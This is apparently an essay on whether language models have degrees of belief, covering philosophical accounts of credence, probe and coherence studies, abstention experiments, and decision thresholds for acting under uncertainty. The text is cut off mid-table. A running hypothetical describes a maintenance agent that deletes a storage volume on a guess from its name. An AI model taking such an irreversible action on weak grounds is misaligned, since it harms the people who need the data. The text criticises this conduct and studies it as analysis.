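A model that has learned to print "65%" next to answers that are right 65% of the time may or may not believe anything. It could be reproducing a way of talking that was highly rewarded in training. If so, it would have no belief for evidence to support, and calling the agent "95% sure" that a volume is unused would only describe its output. Philosophers have tried to work out what else a system would need in order to have beliefs, and several experiments from 2026 test whether language models have it.

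### Uncertain data and uncertain systems

Information can leave a question open without making anyone uncertain about it. Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, gives the example of someone whose evidence doesn't settle whether there are intelligent aliens on a distant planet, but who is completely sure that there are. The reverse happens too, as when someone has conclusive evidence that they can learn Italian and still doubts it. Rosa calls uncertainty in the information *epistemic* and uncertainty in the thinker's own stance *subjective*. (Machine-learning researchers use "epistemic" differently, for uncertainty that comes from ignorance.)

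The two can also differ in a neural network. Suppose the people who label product reviews as sincere or sarcastic disagree about reviews that say "Thanks a lot". A network that learns from their labels may still classify such a review as sincere without any sign of doubt. Similarly, the first maintenance agent may go straight to the delete command even though the name `test-copy-old` doesn't show whether anybody needs the volume.

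Rosa also argues that some uncertainty is an attitude to a question rather than a credence. Maria, a young student, knows that the solar system has eight planets but has never heard of any of them. Her teacher asks which is the largest. Maria understands the question and is uncertain about the answer, yet she has no credence that it is Jupiter, because she can't yet think about Jupiter. Her uncertainty doesn't have to be a belief that she doesn't know the answer either, since small children and animals can be uncertain without thinking about their own knowledge. An agent that asks "which team uses this volume?" without a list of teams is in a similar position, and asking for its confidence wouldn't capture this kind of uncertainty.

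Rosa thinks a number stored in a system counts as uncertainty only if the system uses it that way. For example, a program that stores 0.9 for a claim should produce 0.1 when asked about the claim's negation. If it produced 1 instead, the 0.9 wouldn't be a degree of confidence, even if the programmer had called it one.

On Rosa's account, a neural network's uncertainty can lie in its connection weights. If the weights cause a network to classify some bears as mammals and give no verdict on others, Rosa would count it as uncertain whether all bears are mammals. This requires an output that means "neither", since a network that can only output 1 for a mammal and 0 for a non-mammal always gives a verdict. A probability in the network's output counts as uncertainty only if a larger system treats it that way, because the network itself does nothing further with it. If the surrounding program accepts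 every claim above 0.8 as true and builds further conclusions on it, then an output of 0.85 is not uncertainty, and the system as a whole has none.

One could say instead that such a system is uncertain but ignores its uncertainty. Rosa grants that this view is attractive because it would let us criticize the system for ignoring its doubts. But a system might contain two networks, one unsure and one certain, and a rule that it follows the certain one. Anyone who holds this view then has to explain when a part's uncertainty belongs to the whole, and Rosa prefers the simpler view.

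The simpler view needs some care when an agent acts once its confidence passes a threshold. A person who leaves the umbrella at home because the chance of rain is 5% isn't certain that it will stay dry. Similarly, an agent that deletes a volume because it is 95% confident the volume is unused may still be uncertain, if it keeps that number and would use it elsewhere, such as to decide whether to make a backup first. But if it writes "volume 17 is unused" in its notes and drops the number, Rosa's verdict seems right.

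### What it means to say that a model is 75% confident

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about how researchers attribute credences, or degrees of confidence, to models. The first is that researchers generally mean these attributions literally. The attributions aren't shorthand for next-word probabilities, because researchers attribute confidence in claims about films or logic, not just about which word comes next. Many researchers also seem to mean more than that they can extract a useful number from the model. They say that they want models to be honest about their confidence, and warn that a model could appear calibrated by imitating a calibrated person. This warning makes sense only if they think a model has an actual degree of confidence that its stated confidence could misrepresent.

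The second claim is that such credences plausibly exist. Keeling and Street take a credence to be a mental state that helps to cause behaviour, and they allow that a computer could have one. The best argument for this claim is that credences would explain what models can do. A model can find its way around a simulated environment with commands like "move left" and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But statistical patterns in language might also explain this.

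Other evidence comes from probes, which are small separate programs that researchers train to read a property off a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text). Probes can predict better than chance whether a sentence is true. Keeling and Street point out that a probe could do this even if the activations represented desires, as long as the desires were correlated with the truth. A representation of truth might also be all-or-nothing. Keeling and Street judge the evidence inconclusive.

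Their third claim is that the usual methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. A stated confidence is one of several that the model might have produced, because software picks its words partly at random. This isn't a very serious problem by itself, since a researcher can ask many times. Researchers can also count answers. If a model names David Fincher as the director of *Fight Club* in 95 attempts out of 100, perhaps its credence is about 0.95. But the count depends on a setting called temperature, *T*, which the user chooses. If *x*ₖ is the model's raw score for word *k*, the probability of that word is

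$$p_k = \frac{e^{x_k/T}}{\sum_i e^{x_i/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives "True" a probability of 0.75 and "False" 0.25 at a temperature of 1. The probability of "True" rises to 0.9 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.63 at a temperature of 2. The model's weights don't change, so its credence presumably doesn't either. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the usual value in training, and sampling from all possible words. Even then, they say, nobody has explained why the frequency of an answer should match a degree of belief.

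Reading a model's confidence directly from its probabilities is also difficult. The probability of "Yes" leaves out other affirmative answers, such as "sure" and "absolutely". A researcher can add these in, but some probability also goes to irrelevant words like "triangle", so the affirmative and negative answers don't add up to 1. Dividing each by their total corrects this, and the True-or-False recipe for log-probability confidence does essentially the same thing. This still ignores words like "probably" and "unsure", which also express attitudes to the claim, and there is no obvious way to combine a 70% probability of "Yes" with a 12% probability of "probably". Rewording the question can also change all of these figures.

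These objections show that none of the readings is a credence by definition, but a reading could still be good evidence of one. Researchers can test this by checking whether the readings behave as credences should.

### Four conditions for a belief inside a model

Economists can find out what people believe by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a representation of truth. They give four conditions that this representation should meet, and it can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

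*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about things the model should know. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because other properties, such as being easy to verify online, correlate with truth in any usable set of test sentences. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein retested probes that Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had designed. On one set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the set included negated sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", so the probes had evidently been detecting something other than truth.

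*Coherence* requires degrees of belief to obey the laws of probability, at least roughly, and to stay the same when a sentence is reworded. The representation should also cover combined sentences, so a method that works for "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" should also work for the two joined by "and". Coherence isn't enough either, because a representation of whether most Westerners believe a sentence may pass the same tests.

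*Uniformity* requires one way of reading the representation to work across subjects. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for the researcher's convenience, and there is some evidence that models don't always meet it. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern of activations that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities.

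The last condition, *use*, is close to Rosa's. The model has to rely on the representation to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the representation. In one of Herrmann and Levinstein's illustrations, a model advises someone who is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. If researchers push the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, and it then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

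### Do models' credences fit together?

Coherence is the easiest of the four conditions to test, because it requires no answer key. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) uses a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which says that stated probabilities are coherent if and only if no combination of bets priced at those probabilities guarantees a loss. The person who was bound to lose $5 by betting on both sides of a claim fails this test. The same method measures how exploitable a model's probabilities are. The paper tests a model in one role at a time, such as that of a weather forecaster, because it isn't clear that answers in different roles should agree. A sceptic might then ask which role's credences are the model's own.

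Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven recent models on the law of total probability. Suppose that a claim's truth depends on whether its source is careful or careless. A model says that the source is careful with probability 0.7, and that the claim has a probability of 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.4 if not. It is then committed to

$$0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.75$$

If the model answers 0.80 when asked about the claim directly, the two answers conflict. Potash measures the gap in log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds), and here it is about 0.29. Each question went to the model separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. The model also had to infer what the source was like from records, such as the source's past reports.

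Answers can disagree simply because the wording changed, so Potash asked some questions in three ways and estimated how much of the gap remained.

| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
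| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The two best models' direct answers were within two percentage points of their own decompositions on average. The persistent gap was distinguishable from zero for GPT-6.1 Sol, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5. This gap can be larger than the average gap because it covers fewer questions and gives large gaps more influence. Gemini and GLM have the same average gap, but GLM's answers mostly scatter around a consistent value, so averaging several of them should help, while Gemini's inconsistency would remain. Longer reasoning was not associated with better coherence.

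Every model did well on the simpler puzzles that stated all the probabilities, but those require only arithmetic, which a spreadsheet can do. When the claim combined several linked sub-claims, Haiku's direct answers were on average 0.22 higher than its other answers implied, even when every number was stated. DeepSeek's persistent gap on such claims was larger on questions that gave all the numbers (0.36) than on those that didn't. In the qualitative questions, the records used words like "usually", so the models had to form their own numbers. When the claim also combined several linked sub-claims, the average gap reached 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku.

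Within every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. This is partly automatic, because two conflicting answers can't both be right. Incoherence is still a useful warning sign of error when nobody knows the true answer, but it is weaker evidence about belief. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* points out that incoherent reports could mean either that the underlying beliefs are incoherent or that the method doesn't convey them accurately. People's probability judgments are often incoherent too, so incoherence doesn't rule out belief.

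### Does confidence control what a model does?

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) is the most direct test of whether a model's confidence affects its decision to answer or abstain. It comes from a Google DeepMind group that had earlier studied how models compute verbal confidence. The group took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA and gave each one four possible answers. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model. These models are now old, and they had to answer with a single number, without reasoning first. The group excluded a Llama model from the analysis because it abstained only 4% of the time.

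In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded each model's log-probability confidence in its answer, after adjusting the temperature on a separate set of 1,000 questions so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible. In a separate step, they showed each model its answer and asked it to pick one of ten levels of confidence, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers had not yet mentioned abstaining, so the option couldn't have influenced either measure.

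The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them did. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, and its accuracy on the rest rose from 63.7% to 69.1%. Kumaran and colleagues then fitted a curve that predicts abstention from the confidence *c* measured in the first phase. For a question of average difficulty, it has the form

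$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(c - t)/\tau}}$$

The threshold *t* is the confidence at which the model abstains half the time, and τ measures how gradually abstention falls as confidence rises. Gemma's fitted threshold was 38.6% and its τ was 0.18. With these values, Gemma would still abstain on about 35% of questions at 50% confidence, so the threshold is not a sharp cut-off. The threshold also depends on how the curve is fitted. The reported threshold for GPT-4o is 77%, but the coefficients for a curve that uses confidence alone give about 56%.

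Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than the question's difficulty, its topic, its wording, or how easily a search could find relevant text. The standardized effect of confidence was roughly ten times as large as that of any other factor. Confidence alone still left much of the variation unexplained, scoring 0.106 on a scale where 0 is no better than always predicting the average abstention rate and 1 is perfect.

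In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues tried to change Gemma's confidence by altering its activations. They took the difference between its average activations on 25 questions where its confidence was high and on 25 where it was low, then added or subtracted that difference while Gemma worked on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest shift towards low confidence, about 28% with no shift, and 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest low-confidence shift and 53.7% with the strongest high-confidence shift, as one would expect if the extra answers were ones it was less likely to get right.

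In the fourth phase, each model was instructed to abstain if its confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. All the models abstained more as the threshold rose, and their first-phase confidence still predicted which questions they skipped. The last column below shows the threshold at which a model with 80% confidence would abstain half the time. That threshold would be 80% for a model that followed the instruction exactly.

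| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Fitted threshold in phase 2 | Halfway point at 80% confidence in phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27.2% | 38.6% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 77% | 46% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82.0% | 74.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen 80B | 43.8% | 67.5% | 67.1% |

Only DeepSeek came close to 80%. Gemma barely responded to the original wording of the instruction, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstentions at the 100% threshold. A disposition that depends this much on wording is less like a person's settled policy than the fitted curves might make it seem.

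Verbal confidence helped to predict abstention even after the analysis accounted for log-probability confidence. This held for all four models in the second and fourth phases, though the improvement for DeepSeek in the fourth was tiny. The result is surprising because verbal confidence was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for log-probability confidence. The two measures were only moderately correlated, and Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are partial readings of a richer internal state. Given Gemma's activations just before it answered, knowing one measure added almost nothing to a prediction of the other.

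### What a sceptic can still deny

These results are hard to reconcile with the view that a model's confidence is only a way of talking. A measurement that Kumaran and colleagues took before the models had the option to abstain predicted when they would later do so. This meets much of Rosa's functional requirement and Herrmann and Levinstein's condition of use.

A sceptic can object to the third phase, which is supposed to supply the strongest causal evidence. Kumaran and colleagues sorted the questions by the gap between the probabilities of the best answer and option 5, which was abstaining. The pattern they added may therefore partly represent a tendency to choose option 5, in which case adding it would be expected to change how often Gemma abstained. They estimate that about 67% of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26% from a change in the decision rule. But their measure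 of the shift in confidence includes the change in option 5's probability, which is very close to the outcome they want to explain. They used activations from the second phase so that the pattern would come from the setting where they applied it. A pattern from the first phase, when Gemma had no option to abstain, would have been a cleaner test.

The activations also contained information about future abstentions that neither confidence measure captured and that the questions' difficulty and topic didn't explain. Nobody knows whether this information is part of the model's confidence or something else that makes the model abstain.

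It is also unclear which number, if any, is the credence. Keeling and Street's worry about temperature applies here, since the probabilities matched accuracy best at a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o and 29.3 for DeepSeek, far from the value of 1 that Keeling and Street suggest. The temperature-adjusted probabilities also predicted abstention better than the raw ones. This might mean that the adjusted probabilities are closer to what the model uses, or only that the raw ones bunch together near 1, which makes it hard to fit a smooth curve to them.

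Finally, all the questions tested recall of facts in one format. The experiment doesn't show that the same internal state would affect whether an agent runs a command, or that it would work the same way across subjects, as uniformity requires. The cautious conclusion is that these models have states that perform some of the functions of credences in a narrow task. Whether to call those states beliefs depends on how many of those functions a belief must perform.

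### Can any of these measures separate credence from weight?

The models in the abstention experiment may have learned some answers from thousands of pages and others from one. Kumaran and colleagues didn't measure this, so they can't tell whether verbal confidence adds something because it reflects the weight of the evidence. Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions don't cover weight either. They considered asking whether a model's beliefs are reasonable given its evidence, but chose accuracy because it is much easier to test. A correct guess based on a volume's name therefore meets their accuracy condition just as well as a correct conclusion based on ninety days of logs.

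The closest attempt is by Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, who turn Leitgeb's stability test into a score. They used probes to estimate how strongly each of 12 open models supports thousands of statements about cities, medicines and word meanings. For each statement *B* that a model believes, they then paired it with every other statement *x* that the model doesn't disbelieve, and probed the sentence "Given *x*, *B*". The score is

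$$\gamma(B) = \text{share of statements } x \text{ for which } P(B \mid x) > \text{threshold}$$

A model might support "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally but also treat "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible. Its belief about Oslo would then be more fragile than its belief about Paris. A belief fails Leitgeb's test if even one *x* could bring it below the threshold, whereas this score counts how many values of *x* could do so.

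For a typical model, credence accounted for less than half of the variation in stability (46% for cities, 39% for medicines and 47% for word meanings). Dies and colleagues then matched pairs of beliefs with similar credence and had a simulated user challenge the model about each one three times. In 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject, the model's support for its answer moved more, on average, for the less stable beliefs. The differences were small, and only 11 of the 30 were clearly distinguishable from zero. In one of the other six combinations, support clearly moved less for the less stable beliefs.

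This is some evidence that a model's beliefs can differ in resilience when their credences are the same, but it isn't yet a measure of weight. Most of the statements *x* have nothing to do with *B*. Learning that Surat is in India shouldn't change anyone's credence that Oslo is in Norway, so a low score may mean that irrelevant text disturbs the model or the probe. The probed figure is also not quite a conditional probability, because any probability the probe assigns to "neither true nor false" counts against *B*. Stability can also be a fault because, as Dies and colleagues say, a false belief that resists all counterevidence would be very stable.

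A better test would be to ask an agent how evidence that matters would change its credence. Potash's questions already do something like this. In the source example, the credence of 0.75 would rise to 0.9 if the source turned out to be careful and fall to 0.4 if it turned out to be careless, so its resilience with respect to that discovery is 0.65. Potash uses such answers to check coherence, but a developer could use them to measure resilience. The first maintenance agent should say that its credence would fall sharply if the logs showed recent writes, and the second should say that rereading the logs would change nothing. If the two agents gave these answers but were equally ready to delete the volume, they could report the difference in their support but would not be using it to decide how to act.

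## How sure a system must be before it acts

An agent that is 95% sure a volume is unused may be right or badly wrong to delete it, depending on what it stands to gain and lose. Suppose that acting gains 1 unit of utility if the agent is right and costs *L* units if it is wrong, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent's credence that it is right is *p*, the expected utility of acting is

$$p - (1-p)L$$

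This is at least 0, so acting is at least as good as doing nothing, when

$$p \ge \frac{L}{1+L}$$

The right-hand side is the action threshold. If deleting an unused volume gains 1 and deleting one that somebody needs loses 99, the threshold is 99/100 = 0.99. At a credence of 0.95, deletion has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4, so both maintenance agents should leave the volume alone. If a backup reduces the loss to 1, the threshold falls to 0.5. Deletion then has an expected utility of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, so both agents should go ahead. Making an action easier to undo can therefore help an agent as much as finding more evidence.

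The agent should act when the odds that it is right are at least *L* to 1, which here means 99 to 1. The name `test-copy-old` brought the odds to 20 to 1. The owner's word is four times as likely if the volume is unused as if it is in use, so it alone would raise the odds only to 80 to 1.

The threshold also depends on how much the agent gains by acting when it is right. If that gain is *G*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*). Suppose the disk system is about to fill up and crash, and deleting an unused volume would prevent 99 units of damage. Without a backup, *L* is also 99, so the threshold is 99/198 = 0.5.

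A high threshold leaves little room for error in the agent's credence. An agent that is 99.5% sure, but is right only 97% of the time, will lose an average of 2 units per volume it deletes (0.97 − 0.03 × 99 = −2). With a backup, the same overconfidence would do no harm, because 97% is still far above the threshold of one half.

The formula also gives the penalty needed for a chosen threshold. A developer who wants a system to answer only when its probability of being right is at least *t* can deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake, as *Answer or Abstain* (2026) does. A threshold of 0.75 needs a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs a penalty of 9.

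### Acting only on what one knows

This calculation uses credences and leaves out knowledge. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley argue that a person should treat a claim as a reason for acting only if they know it. They also argue that if the best choice depends on whether the claim is true, anyone who knows the claim may treat it as a reason.

Their evidence is the way people criticize one another. In one case, Hannah follows a hunch about which street a restaurant is on, and it turns out to be wrong. Sarah can tell her that she shouldn't have gone that way, because she didn't know the restaurant was there. A doctor who used a needle without knowing it was safe was negligent, even if it turned out to be safe. In another case, a woman whose husband went missing in a war remarries after five years, reasonably believing he is dead. When he returns, he may still complain that she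 shouldn't have remarried without knowing.

Hawthorne and Stanley also use a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. It would be absurd for a ticket-holder to reason "I will lose, so I should sell my ticket for a cent." Hawthorne and Stanley explain this by saying that the ticket-holder doesn't know the ticket will lose. But the action threshold also rules out selling. Selling gains one cent if the ticket loses and costs $4,999.99 if it wins, so the threshold is 0.999998, and the ticket-holder's credence that it will lose is only 0.9999.

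Their rule has better support in cases where the action is right but the reasoning still seems wrong. Suppose someone offers $5 for a lottery ticket with an expected return of $2. The holder should sell, but "I will lose" is still a bad reason for selling. A doctor may also be right to perform a risky operation, even though "the patient won't die" is a bad reason for performing it.

One objection is that people often have to act without knowing. A driver who thinks a restaurant is probably to the left, and can't check, should turn left at a fork. Schwarz makes this objection, arguing that a sensible person looks for an option with a fairly high chance of success and fairly minor downsides. *Must We Act Only on What We Know?* also argues that something short of knowledge can be enough to act on.

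Hawthorne and Stanley reply that the driver can act on a different claim, that the restaurant is *probably* to the left. The driver may well know this, for instance if three of the five people they asked pointed left. The two claims also lead to different behaviour. Someone who believes rain is likely takes an umbrella on a walk, whereas someone who believes it will rain might cancel the walk.

This reply brings their rule much closer to the action threshold, but an agent that acts because "this volume is 95% likely to be unused" must also know that the figure is right. The maintenance agent that counted the volumes and their names may know this. An agent that guessed both numbers doesn't, although the threshold formula would treat its 0.95 the same way.

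### Do the stakes change what someone knows?

Hawthorne and Stanley favour a decision theory in which anything a person knows has a probability of 1. This creates a problem, because 1 is above every action threshold. *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning* (Brown 2008) illustrates the problem with Liz, who knows she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet in which she wins £1 if she was born there and loses her home if she wasn't. If what she knows has a probability of 1, she should accept, which seems crazy.

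One of Hawthorne and Stanley's answers is that high stakes can keep a person from knowing something she would otherwise know. The best-known examples are the bank cases, and *A Remark on the Bank Cases* (Barz, 2021) quotes Stanley's version. Hannah and her wife Sarah are driving home on a Friday and plan to deposit their paychecks, but the lines at the bank are long. In the first case, they have no bills due, and Hannah says she knows the bank will be open tomorrow because she was there on a Saturday two weeks ago. In the second, they have a bill due and almost nothing in their account. Sarah points out that banks change their hours, and Hannah concedes that she doesn't know the bank will be open. She has the same evidence about the bank in both cases, yet both of her statements sound right.

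Barz thinks readers take "the bank will be open tomorrow" in two ways. When little is at stake, they take it to mean the bank is usually open on Saturdays, which Hannah's visit supports quite well. When a lot is at stake, they take it to be about this particular Saturday, for which her evidence is weaker. If so, the stakes change which claim readers have in mind, not what it takes to know a given claim.

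Experiments on whether stakes affect ordinary speakers' judgments about knowledge have had mixed results. In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge* (2019), researchers put bank cases to 4,504 people in 15 countries and found no effect of stakes at any site. But when researchers ask how much evidence somebody would need to know something, people consistently ask for more when the stakes are high. *A puzzle about knowledge ascriptions*, a study of 17 populations in 11 countries, reports that the results of earlier experiments differed in this way depending on how researchers put the question.

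*The Stakes Effect* (Shurakov, 2025) uses a different design, by Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou, in which people first claim to know that the bank will be open and then decide whether to stand by the claim. In the original study, 9.8% took it back when they learned nothing new, 48% when they learned that a lot depended on it, and 96.1% when they received evidence against it. Shurakov repeated the experiment with 600 people across six conditions and again found that raising the stakes made people take back the claim more often.

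The effect also appeared when they had made the claim about somebody else. This is a problem for Stanley's view that the stakes for the *knower* matter, because those stakes hadn't changed. The result fits better with contextualism, the view that the standard for using the word "know" depends on the speaker's situation.

An agent doesn't need to settle this dispute. If missing the deposit would be serious, Hannah should go into the bank and ask about its hours, whichever side is right about the word "know". If high stakes removed knowledge *because* they made acting on it irrational, an agent would have to work out whether to act before it could tell whether it knew. Hawthorne and Stanley make a related complaint about Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath's position, which *Do Practical Matters Affect Whether You Know?* (2014) presents. They think the lack of knowledge should explain why the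 action is irrational, not the other way round.

### The surgeon and the chart

Brown rejects both halves of the knowledge rule. Her main example against the idea that knowledge is *enough* involves a surgeon who examined a patient in the morning and decided to remove the diseased left kidney. That afternoon, with the patient anaesthetized, she stops to read the notes. A puzzled student asks whether she even knows which kidney it is. A nurse replies that of course she does, but that she shouldn't operate before checking, given how bad it would be to remove the wrong one.

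The action threshold explains this well if the surgeon compares operating immediately with her best alternative, which is to check and then operate. Suppose that skipping the check saves one minute if she is right, and that removing the wrong kidney is as bad as losing a million minutes. The threshold for operating without checking is then 0.999999. She can know which kidney to remove and still be less confident than that.

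Brown argues for this by observing that two people can know the same thing with different amounts of support. One filmgoer reads in the paper that a film starts at seven, and another reads the same listing and also phones the cinema. Both know when the film starts, but the second is in a stronger position, as is the surgeon with the chart compared to the surgeon without it. If some decisions require more support than others, the second filmgoer may be ready to act when the first isn't.

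Brown challenges the idea that knowledge is *necessary* with the case of a woman who checks an online timetable and plans to catch the 12.20 express. Unknown to her, a hacker has replaced all the timetables with last season's, which happen to list the same train. Most philosophers would say she doesn't know there is a 12.20 express, since she is right only by luck. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable for her to plan on catching it. Hawthorne and Stanley would say she breaks the rule but has a good excuse. Brown thinks this misdescribes the case, because the woman's reasoning seems right and not merely excusable.

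Hawthorne and Stanley suggest another answer to cases like Liz's bet, which is that accepting the bet may be right this time but reveal a bad habit. Someone who accepts such bets will also accept them when she only thinks she knows. Brown replies that if such mistakes are likely enough to make the habit bad, they also cast doubt on whether she knows in this case. But a habit that very rarely leads to disaster can still be bad if the disaster is large enough and the gain is tiny. A company that runs the same agent on thousands of volumes has to judge the habit, because it will meet the rare cases too.

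Brown's conclusion that the required support varies with the situation seems right for agents. No single standard, whether knowledge or a credence of 0.95, suits both deleting data that has a backup and deleting data that doesn't. The knowledge rule still explains why an agent should record "95% likely to be unused" instead of "unused", and why people object to a lucky guess. It also raises the question of whether the agent has good grounds for the number it uses, which the formula leaves out.

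### Do models become more cautious when errors cost more?

A model that followed the action threshold would decline more questions as the penalty for a mistake rose. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models do this with a method called RiskEval. They told ten models that a right answer scored 1 point, "ABSTAIN" scored 0, and a wrong answer lost a stated number of points, from 0.1 to 100. The models also had to state their confidence. The questions came from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and GSM8K (grade-school math word problems).

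A penalty of 0.1 gives a threshold of about 0.09, and a penalty of 100 gives one of about 0.99, but the models abstained at almost the same low rate throughout. Their stated confidence also hardly changed, as it should, because the penalty for a mistake doesn't affect how likely an answer is to be right. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

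Wang and colleagues then applied the threshold themselves, withholding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. They report scores divided by 1 plus the penalty. On this scale, abstaining still scores 0, and the average score for the questions a model answers is simply

$$\text{accuracy} - \text{threshold}$$

The table gives average scores for six of the models at penalties of 10 or more, where the threshold is at least 0.91.

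| Model | Average stated confidence, HLE | HLE: model decides | HLE: threshold applied | GPQA: model decides | GPQA: threshold applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.517 | −0.169 | −0.063 | 0.007 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | −0.775 | −0.462 | −0.149 | −0.058 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | −0.842 | −0.185 | −0.288 | −0.020 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with thinking | 76% | −0.610 | −0.033 | −0.107 | 0.002 |
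| GPT-5-mini | 67% | −0.537 | −0.087 | −0.181 | 0.007 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | −0.688 | −0.004 | −0.274 | 0.000 |

The threshold helped every model a lot on HLE, but all ten would still have done better by never answering, which scores 0. Gemini 3 Flash improved from −0.517 to −0.169. It stayed below 0 because its stated confidence was far too high, with a calibration error of 0.499. If a model's stated confidence is 95% but it is right 40% of the time, it passes a threshold of 0.91 and loses about half a point per answer on this scale. GPT-5-nano scored best on HLE, probably because its lower confidence led the rule to withhold nearly all its answers.

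On GPQA, Gemini 3 Flash had a calibration error of only 0.066, and the threshold brought its score just above zero. On GSM8K, the models made few mistakes and the threshold mattered little. The threshold slightly lowered GPT-5-nano's score there because the model was underconfident, so many of its right answers were withheld.

These results show two separate faults. The models didn't use their stated confidence to decide, and on hard questions that confidence was too high to be useful. An outside program can correct the first fault by applying a threshold to the stated confidence, but this doesn't make the confidence more accurate. Kalai and colleagues' open-rubric results pointed to the same overconfidence.

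Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's stated confidence may not match its internal confidence, which might be closer to what drives its decisions. All ten models date from 2025, and most are smaller, cheaper models, so the results may not hold for the best current ones.

### Thresholds stated as a confidence level

The four models that Kumaran and colleagues tested did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. Part of the reason may be that the experiment gave them the threshold directly as a confidence level, whereas RiskEval gave only the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) describes an earlier study by Wu and others in which leading models refused more as the penalty grew, but not in the way that would have maximized their score. They chose better when the researchers separated the steps of answering, estimating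 confidence and working out the expected value.

It is also easier for a model to adjust to a threshold than to follow it correctly. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions when the threshold was only 10%. A blind guess among the four answers would be right 25% of the time, so GPT-4o should have answered nearly every question. Gemma 3 27B gave its own confidence too little weight. In Kumaran and colleagues' fitted model, a 1-percentage-point rise in its confidence offset a rise of only about 0.66 points in the threshold.

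The experiments also differed in how models abstained. Kumaran and colleagues' models only had to pick a number, whereas RiskEval's models wrote out an answer and a confidence, and had to use a special word to abstain. A model that has begun to write an answer may be less likely to abandon it. Kumaran and colleagues had also chosen Gemma's wording for its effect. Overconfidence alone can't explain the RiskEval result, because Wang and colleagues judged each decision by the model's stated confidence. At high penalties, only 40% of Gemini 3 Flash's decisions were the ones its confidence called for.

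Neither experiment changed only the form of the rule, so they can't show which of these differences matters most. The safer design is to calculate the threshold in ordinary code and compare it with a confidence figure that has been reliable on similar cases, so that the model doesn't have to turn a penalty into a threshold or apply it.

### Rewarding abstention

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) also changed only the prompt, but they added a reward for abstaining. They ask the model for a confidence figure, tell it the payoffs, and give it five principles, such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1, and "I don't know" earns 0.4.

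If the payoffs are *α* for a right answer, −*β* for a wrong one and *γ* for abstaining, answering is at least as good as abstaining when

$$p\alpha - (1-p)\beta \ge \gamma, \quad \text{or} \quad p \ge \frac{\beta+\gamma}{\alpha+\beta}$$

With the main payoffs, the threshold is 1.4/2 = 0.7. Without the reward for abstaining, it would be 0.5.

Zong and colleagues tested the prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many of them obscure. Whenever a model abstained, they had it give its best guess afterwards so they could check whether the withheld answer was right.

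| Model | Answered: plain question → I-CALM | Wrong among answers given: plain question → I-CALM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 56% | 53% → 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% → 71% | 44% → 32% |
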